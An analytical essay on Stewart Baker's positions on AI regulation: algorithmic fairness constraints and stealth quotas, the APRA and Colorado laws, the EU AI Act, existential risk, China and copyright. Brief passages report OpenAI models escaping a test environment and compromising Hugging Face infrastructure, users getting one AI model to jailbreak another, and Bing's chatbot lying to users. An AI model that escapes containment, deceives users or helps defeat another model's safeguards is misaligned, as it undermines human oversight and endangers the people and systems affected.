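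### What a fairness constraint costs

Developers use the methods Baker described. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress* (2024), he quoted advice on "fairness constraints" from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. One kind of constraint changes the model's predictions afterwards, for example by giving each group its own passing score. Another penalises the model during training for unequal results. Baker compared this to a company that trains its promotion algorithm to favour engineers who are good at softball. After that, nobody would need to mention softball for the company to get the best managers consistent with winning the office tournament.

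The 1991 statute already forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on job tests, which seems to cover separate passing scores for an algorithm's rankings. A penalty applied during training is harder to detect and is the better example of a stealth quota.

The loss of accuracy depends on how the replacements compare with the people dropped. In the hiring example, suppose the seven people dropped from group A each had a 70% chance of doing the job well, and their replacements have a 65% chance. The employer loses about a third of one good employee out of 100. If the replacements have only a 30% chance, it loses nearly three. Baker wrote that a constrained model might be "much less accurate". That is possible, but candidates near the cut-off often have similar chances of doing the job well.

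Sometimes an employer can reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes and produce different disparities. Suppose 80 of the first model's 100 choices would do well. A second model, trained on slightly different information, picks 65 people from group A and 35 from group B, and 80 of them would also do well, so the employer loses nothing by using it. Some people in group A would have got the job under the first model, but they have no obvious right to its use when another is just as accurate. Lawyers and computer scientists call the second model a "less discriminatory algorithm", and the last stage of a disparate impact case is about whether one was available. There isn't always one, and the closer the first model is to perfect prediction, the less an equally accurate model can differ from it.

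All of this assumes that the model's answers are worth matching. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law disputed that before a House subcommittee, arguing that algorithms often mistake the long-term effects of discrimination for the traits of individuals (*Statement of David Brody*, 2024). He cited a review of more than two million mortgage applications, in which lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. The public data behind that review lacked credit scores, so applicants counted as similar may have differed in creditworthiness.

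Brody's point is strongest when the training data record somebody's judgement. In Baker's example, a promotion algorithm learns from the engineers a company has promoted. If managers used to pass over women, the model that predicts promotions most accurately is the one that best imitates those managers, and a constraint might make it better at finding good engineers. Loan defaults are events rather than judgements, although past discrimination may have helped cause them. In the 2021 debate, Baker called it "a cop out" to assume that there was probably bias in the training data. He wanted critics to test other explanations first, which is reasonable, but a company that never measures disparities has little reason to test explanations for them.

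### The federal bills

Baker first criticized the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which a House committee had approved by 53 votes to 2, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both from 2022. The blueprint objected to "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact. Baker thought the qualifier had no effect, because the document also called for mitigating any disparity that could cause meaningful harm. He wrote that the blueprint "would force" companies to eliminate disparities, but it was nonbinding advice.

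The ADPPA would have been binding, but it stalled. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), appeared as a draft in April 2024. It would have required companies that developed algorithms to evaluate them "to reduce the risk of" harms, including disparate impact by race, sex, religion or disability. Baker claimed that if minorities did poorly on a lifeguards' swimming test, the employer would have to adjust its spreadsheet until their scores matched everyone else's. The draft didn't require matching scores. In the hiring example, replacing a badly designed test and ending up at 68 and 32 would reduce the disparity without removing it.

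His criticism of what the draft left out was stronger. He read it as having no business necessity defence, so a company with a good reason for a disparity couldn't be sure when it had done enough. The draft also allowed companies to use protected characteristics for "self-testing" against discrimination, or to diversify a pool of applicants, participants or customers. Brody read this as permission to look for bias and recruit more widely. Baker expected Harvard to call its freshman class a "participant pool" and bring back the racial preferences that the Supreme Court had struck down in 2023. That interpretation is strained, and Congress could not have exempted public universities from the Constitution anyway, but the wording was loose enough that a university might have tried it.

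Brody supported the bill but shared some of Baker's complaints about its drafting. He called its definition of an algorithm "critically broken" because it covered any use of a computer. Baker said the definition would cover "an aging Chromebook running a spreadsheet". Brody also wanted to delete an exemption for advertising to underrepresented groups because he feared it would permit "whites only" advertisements.

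A second draft in May dropped the disparate impact language but would still have required companies to assess and mitigate harm to "an individual or group of individuals". Baker warned that regulators could treat a group's lack of a proportionate share as harm. A third draft in June dropped the civil rights and algorithmic discrimination provisions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust* (2024), Baker declared "a complete victory" and said there was "no doubt" that committee members and staff had been changing the bill in response to his posts, though he admitted he didn't know which ones.

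The timing fits his claim, and in April few people expected opposition to the anti-discrimination provisions. Andrews reports in *How the proposed APRA could impact AI* that Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports thought they would be uncontroversial, since hardly anyone would say "out loud" that companies shouldn't check for bias. But the drafters gave no reason for their first retreat, and Republicans were fighting among themselves over other issues in the bill, which was enough reason to drop anything conservatives disliked. Baker may well have drawn attention to the provisions, but his own account is weak evidence that he got them removed. The committee later cancelled its vote on the bill, which never passed.

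### Baker's amendment

Baker wanted Congress to do more than delete the provisions. Between the second and third drafts, he proposed his own rule, which he called "a very rough cut". It would have barred anyone from training, prompting or otherwise engineering an algorithm using race, sex or a similar characteristic to affect its outcomes. The only exception was for repairing the effects of proven discrimination that had "directly and proximately" distorted the data. Even then, the people disadvantaged by the adjustment would have to be identified and told, and could challenge it.

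The notice requirement is the best part because it directly addresses the secrecy he complained about. It also looks workable in cases like the hiring example. A vendor could keep an unconstrained version of the model, run both versions on the same applicants, and identify the seven people who would otherwise have been hired.

The ban is too broad even for Baker's purposes. He had recommended more varied training photos to fix errors in face recognition, and he wrote in the same post that better accuracy should always come before identity-based adjustments. But a developer who collects more photos of Black faces so that a system recognises Black people better is using race in training to affect outcomes. Read literally, the amendment forbids this unless someone proves an act of discrimination. It might also stop an employer from choosing the less biased of two equally accurate models.

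### Colorado's law

The federal bills did not pass, but Colorado adopted SB 205 in May 2024. After learning of the law from a reader, Baker called Colorado the first state to impose stealth quotas. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age or other protected characteristics. Baker conceded that this might mean only deliberate discrimination, but thought it "much more likely" that courts would read disparate impact and group fairness into the definition.

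The word "impact" supports Baker's argument. The word "unlawful" makes quotas a less obvious consequence, because existing employment law generally allows a disparity that an employer can justify. SB 205 also did not require equal results. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take "reasonable care" against discrimination. Developers had to disclose known risks, and users had to assess the system's impact and notify the people affected. Like APRA, the law exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

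Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but an order can't repeal the 1991 statute, and workers can still sue.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that SB 205 compelled discrimination by making companies prevent unintentional disparities, and authorised it through the diversity exemption. Baker had made the same two charges against the ADPPA and APRA. He died six days after the department's announcement, before any court had ruled on the argument.

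The legislature acted first, and on 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, it drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk programmes and impact assessments built around it. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that legislators had removed important safety and testing requirements. SB 205 never came into force, so it offers no evidence on whether companies would have responded with quotas.

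The repeal of Colorado's 2024 AI law also doesn't clearly show that legislators agreed with Baker's theory. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to broader worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

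Under the new law, companies remain liable for decisions that violate existing discrimination law, so the incentive Baker feared remains. People who are turned down will get a plain-language account of the algorithm's role, and can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. This provides some of the openness he wanted, but the account need not reveal that someone lost the job because of a demographic adjustment.

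Other jurisdictions have gone further. The American Conservative's *Democrats Weaponize AI Regulation to Push DEI* repeats the quota charge and lists New York City's annual bias audits of hiring tools, along with rules in Illinois and California against employers using AI that has discriminatory effects.

The xAI case was still pending in October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) has given xAI 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. Those rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

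## Baker on AI executive orders, the EU AI Act, China and existential risk

Baker objected to Colorado's law and the federal bills because of what he thought companies would do to comply, but he didn't think AI was harmless. In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "godfather of AI", left Google and warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. In *How Worried Should We Be About “Existential” AI Risk?*, Baker (2023) responded that existential risks were "a bigger concern", but that he was "deeply skeptical about other efforts to regulate AI, especially for bias".

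He didn't say what they were bigger than. He may have meant bigger than bias, or only bigger than his guest Mark MacCarthy allowed. In the version of the notes on The Volokh Conspiracy, *How worried should we be about "existential" AI risk?*, he called the risks "a real concern" and made no comparison. His later statements make the ranking clearer.

### The argument with Mark MacCarthy

MacCarthy, who had written a book in favour of regulating digital industries, called the existential risks of AI a fantasy. When AI researchers publicly asked for more attention to them a month later, he dismissed this as a "sci-fi distraction". Baker summed up MacCarthy's attitude to future dangers as "let's worry about tomorrow tomorrow". He wrote in Lawfare's *Debating AI Regulation* that MacCarthy thought the real issues were copyright, privacy, fraud and competition.

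Baker doubted that anything on MacCarthy's list needed a new AI law. Copyright owners were already suing, the Federal Trade Commission was ready to pursue fraud and monopolies, and privacy harms were "still speculative". He was "utterly flummoxed" that people on the left refused to discuss existential threats until governments had dealt with these other matters.

Human extinction from AI was speculative too, so Baker needed some other reason to treat it differently. The usual reason is how much is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people averages out to eight million deaths. Baker didn't do this calculation or put a probability on the danger, but he had reasoned similarly about smallpox in *Skating on Stilts*. MacCarthy could have answered that nobody knows the probability, and that the same calculation gives eight deaths if the chance is one in a billion.

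Baker's fullest statement on existential risk is *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in April 2024. He was surprised by how many people saw no reason to worry about "proliferating or runaway AI", meaning dangerous systems in too many hands or systems that escape human control. He thought some of them just wanted a clever take. Many others, he wrote, feared that talking about the end of the world would distract from "the dire danger of face recognition". MacCarthy had used the word "distraction", but his motive for dismissing the risk doesn't show that the risk is real. Baker had admitted in 2010 that ideology coloured everyone's worries about the future, including his own.

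He recommended the Gladstone Report, which a small company had written for the State Department's export control agency. He found its account of the danger more persuasive than its "prescriptions for avoiding disaster through regulation", which included requiring companies to get government permission to train the most powerful models. He didn't say what he would do instead.

### Baker and the AI safety movement

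In *What Makes AI Safe?*, Baker (2023) wrote that he had "no doubt" that a potential existential issue lay beneath the most ambitious AI safety work, but he was critical of the people working on it. He called the term "AI safety" opaque, and also toxic because of the "ideological purges" by the "trust and safety" departments that police social media posts. He seems to have feared that companies would use safety as a pretext for political filtering, which he later accused Google of doing with Gemini.

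In October 2023 several eminent researchers urged AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety and security, and to accept liability for serious harm. In his episode notes on Lawfare, Baker doubted that this advice would have much impact. He and his guest Scott Shapiro also wondered how dangerous AI could be when the best systems got multiplication right only 85% of the time. This was a poor argument even then, since a system that is bad at arithmetic can still be good at hacking. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

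In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose control of OpenAI was meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Rohrschach AI* (2023), Baker reviewed theories about the firing, from a split over how fast to develop AI to Altman's "slippery ambition", without choosing one. He listed "illusions about using corporate governance to ensure AI governance" among the losers. The board did fail to keep Altman out. But if companies can't restrain themselves, that is usually an argument for government regulation, and Baker was mocking most of that too.

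He also scorned the safety measures inside the models. The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Do AI Trust and Safety Measures Deserve to Fail?* (2023) covers a paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found that AI models discriminated by race, gender and age. Telling a model that it "really, really, really" must not do so reduced the problem dramatically. Baker pointed out that the bias had gone against older white men. He took the paper to mean that the technology was a "cool toy" that nobody should use for anything important, though he might have welcomed the fix, because an instruction to ignore race and sex is individual fairness in his sense and sets no target for the results.

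The same notes contain what Baker called good news for people who hate AI's "ham-handed political correctness". Users could ask one AI model how to "jailbreak" another, or get around its built-in refusals, which might make jailbreaking 25 times faster. But a jailbreak that produces a tasteless joke may also produce advice on making a weapon. Baker had warned about smallpox in the garage and would soon warn about proliferating AI, so he had good reason to want some refusals to hold.

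### The "Brussels Defect"

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that its core is modelled on European product safety law. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. ChatGPT came out a year and a half after the proposal and didn't fit this scheme, because the same general-purpose model can write a poem or screen job applicants.

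The European Parliament wanted binding rules for such models. In November 2023 France and Germany, which had promising AI companies of their own, demanded an overhaul, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. In *The Brussels Defect*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker wrote that the EU had acted too early in pursuit of the Brussels Effect, the tendency of its rules to become world standards. He compared this to launching a product too early, which venture capitalists say is worse than launching it too late. The Act faced what looked like a third rewrite. He claimed that its drafters had set out to hurt American AI companies and had hurt French and German ones by accident. Later that month he proposed renaming it the "OBE Act", because it had so often been overtaken by events.

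The negotiators reached a deal in December. Baker responded with a four-panel cartoon in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The EU AI Act* (2024), introducing it by asking how such a thing could happen in the home of the Brussels Effect. In his podcast notes from the same week, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Triangulating Apple*, he answered that the EU had "rushed" the Act to market to beat the competition, so it was flawed and likely to have "unintended and disastrous consequences". He also accused the EU of using technology rules to protect its failing tech sector, though he noted that the sector seemed unhappy with the Act.

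Baker had also attacked the EU's efforts in July 2023 to persuade other countries to adopt the Act's framework. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Leaders Bring Washington a Bag of Promises*, he wrote that people who don't want to be called "regulatory neocolonialists" shouldn't tell former European colonies to change their laws. But he also described the campaign as "struggling", which suggests that other governments felt free to refuse.

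The Brussels Effect can work without persuading governments, because companies follow EU rules elsewhere when running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *You can't spell INFOSEC without the SEC*, Baker gave some evidence that this was failing. Facebook was changing its advertising model to satisfy European privacy regulators, but only in Europe. The video site Rumble had withdrawn from France when the government told it to drop Russian state channels.

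### Whether the Act came too early

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. By April 2026, according to lawyers at Skadden, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, wanted new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. They were still negotiating the final text.

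This is good evidence for Baker. The Commission originally wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton" around these standards, but the EU wrote the law before the standards. A company can't do much about a duty to make its system accurate enough until someone settles how to measure accuracy. Kaminski and Selbst also think the Act is poorly designed for export.

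The negotiators kept the law's main structure, though, and both the Council and the Parliament wanted to add a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The comparison with start-ups is also weaker than it sounds, because a start-up that launches too early may run out of money before it can fix the product. A legislature can amend a law, although this imposes some cost on companies that prepared for the old version.

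EU lawmakers added the Act's rules on general-purpose models late in the drafting, as part of the rewriting that Baker mocked. Those rules bear more directly on the dangers he took seriously than the older rules on hiring and similar uses do.

The case for acting early is that a regulator has to exist before an emergency to help in one. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which the Act had created inside the Commission. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with American state laws, which recent assessments suggest may be ill-equipped for such events. The Institute's headline includes the words "If We're Lucky", so the legal duty to report is apparently less secure than this one disclosure might suggest. Baker had made the same argument about biotechnology, where he wanted safeguards in place before anyone died.

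### Schumer, company promises and Biden's order

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a plan for bipartisan AI regulation within months. Baker's guest Jordan Schneider admired the project, but Baker wrote in Lawfare's *Sen. Schumer Tackles AI Regulation* that he was "more skeptical". In July he called Schumer's AI amendments to the annual defence bill "overhyped". He didn't give his reasons in either set of notes, but he was right about the timing. In May 2024 Schumer's group produced a policy roadmap instead of a comprehensive bill.

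Also in July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and ways of marking AI-generated content. Baker and his guest Gus Hurwitz went through this "bag of promises" and found some empty and others substantial. Baker doesn't specify which in his notes in The Volokh Conspiracy.

Joe Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October. Chessie Lockhart, a guest on the podcast, had expected it to focus on government purchasing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration fails forward on China chip exports*, Baker doubted that purchasing rules would have "much bite", because the government was buying so little AI. The order went further, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety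 tests to the government. It also directed federal agencies to work on discrimination and security.

Baker first said the order "may or may not actually have real impact". A week later, after another guest, Jim Dempsey, had studied the details, Baker found it "surprisingly regulatory". He predicted "a flood" of detailed rules for the rest of Biden's term. He also mocked the White House budget office's guidance on how agencies should use AI, while Dempsey insisted the guidance would affect federal contracts.

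In his notes on the two episodes, Baker does not separately assess the reporting requirement, the anti-discrimination measures or the security provisions. The omission matters most for the reporting requirement, the part closest to his worries about catastrophe. In his January 2024 notes, he does credit NIST with "some good questions" about AI safety standards, which it was asking in order to carry out Biden's order.

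In the same week as the order, a large group of countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Baker dismissed it in The Volokh Conspiracy, writing that it had little substance and bound nobody, so "if you missed it, you didn't really miss much".

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Three days later he issued a new one that effectively ended the safety-testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In 2026 his administration began considering government review of new models, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what the latest systems could do.

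None of Baker's podcast notes and articles discussed here mentions SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models.

### The race with China

In 2023, some American politicians, including Senator Mark Warner, complained that the EU or China was getting ahead of the United States in regulating AI. Baker replied in Lawfare that anyone who said this "doesn't quite understand the race we're running". He presumably meant that the race that mattered was to build the technology, and that a country could lose it despite regulating first. His reply addresses people who want rules just to keep up, but not the worry that whoever regulates first sets the terms for everyone else. Baker evidently thought the EU was trying to do that.

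Baker wanted the government to hold China back. In *AI Off the Rails*, Baker (2023) discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been lying to users and professing love for them, and this led him to propose a plan for stopping China from ever developing serious AI. The notes don't explain the plan. When the Biden administration sharply tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China that October, Baker suggested that the earlier rules must have failed if they needed so much repair, but he seems not to have objected to the policy itself.

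In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defenestration at OpenAI*, Baker reported that nobody on his panel objected to U.S.-China talks about the danger of letting AI run nuclear command and control.

Baker worried that domestic rules might slow American agencies and companies. In April 2024, he picked out a story arguing that the NSA, his old agency, might have to sit out the AI revolution. Models need huge amounts of training data, almost all large collections include data about Americans, and rules and traditions restrict what intelligence agencies may do with it. His experience with "the wall" before the September 11 attacks probably helps explain why this bothered him.

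His most detailed proposal for government intervention in AI concerned copyright. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from a pirate site. The judge had ruled that training an AI on books was "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that downloading pirated copies was not. In *Anthropic’s Settlement Shows the U.S. Can’t Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, Baker (2025) called AI copyright lawsuits a threat to national security. About forty were under way, early rulings conflicted, and appeals could last into the 2030s. He expected that Chinese courts wouldn't tolerate such claims.

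American law lets a copyright owner claim up to $150,000 for each work without proving any loss. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book, covering roughly 500,000 books, for which the maximum claim would be $75 billion. Baker guessed that an author loses "a couple of bucks" when someone pirates a copy, which comes to about $1 million for the same books, plus a similar sum for publishers.

Baker wanted Trump to invoke the Defense Production Act and order copyright owners to license their works for AI training. A tribunal within the executive branch would set a reasonable royalty. He pointed out that the United States already has compulsory copyright licences, with rates set by a government board. Congress created those licences, but Baker expected any bill to end in stalemate, so he wanted the president to act without Congress.

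He relied partly on a clause in the Act that lets the president proceed "without regard to the limitations of existing law". That clause is in the part of the Act about government purchases and sales, so it probably doesn't let a president change the copyright remedies that private parties have against each other. Gardner (2025), in *Does Trump Need Spider-Man to Win the A.I. War?*, called the proposal one of the more absurd arguments he had come across that year. He predicts a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Baker meant his royalty to be that compensation, but authors who had just received $3,000 a book would be unlikely to accept two dollars as fair.

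The Defense Production Act is also a risky tool for anyone who wants to help AI companies. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports.

### Security rules and bias rules

Baker could fear catastrophe from AI and oppose laws against bias without contradicting himself, because he thought those laws did damage through hidden quotas, however dangerous AI was in other ways. He also consistently preferred measures that strengthened the United States against foreign enemies, and chip controls and compulsory licences both fit that preference.

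Baker was less consistent about how much power to trust officials with. When he attacked the federal privacy bill, he warned that regulators would stretch its vague wording to demand proportional results, but in 2025 he urged the president to stretch a vaguely worded defence law to cover novels and newspaper articles. He had also reversed himself on copyright. In 2023 he had told MacCarthy that the existing lawsuits made new AI rules unnecessary.

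The race with China is harder to reconcile with Baker's fear of runaway AI. In the copyright article, he argued that anything reducing productive investment in AI affects national security. The same argument would count against requiring companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety or to pause a dangerous training run. Keeping advanced chips from China could slow proliferation, but it wouldn't stop an American company from losing control of its own system. In the article, Baker anticipates "truly transformational AI" and armies of autonomous weapons but doesn't mention existential risk.
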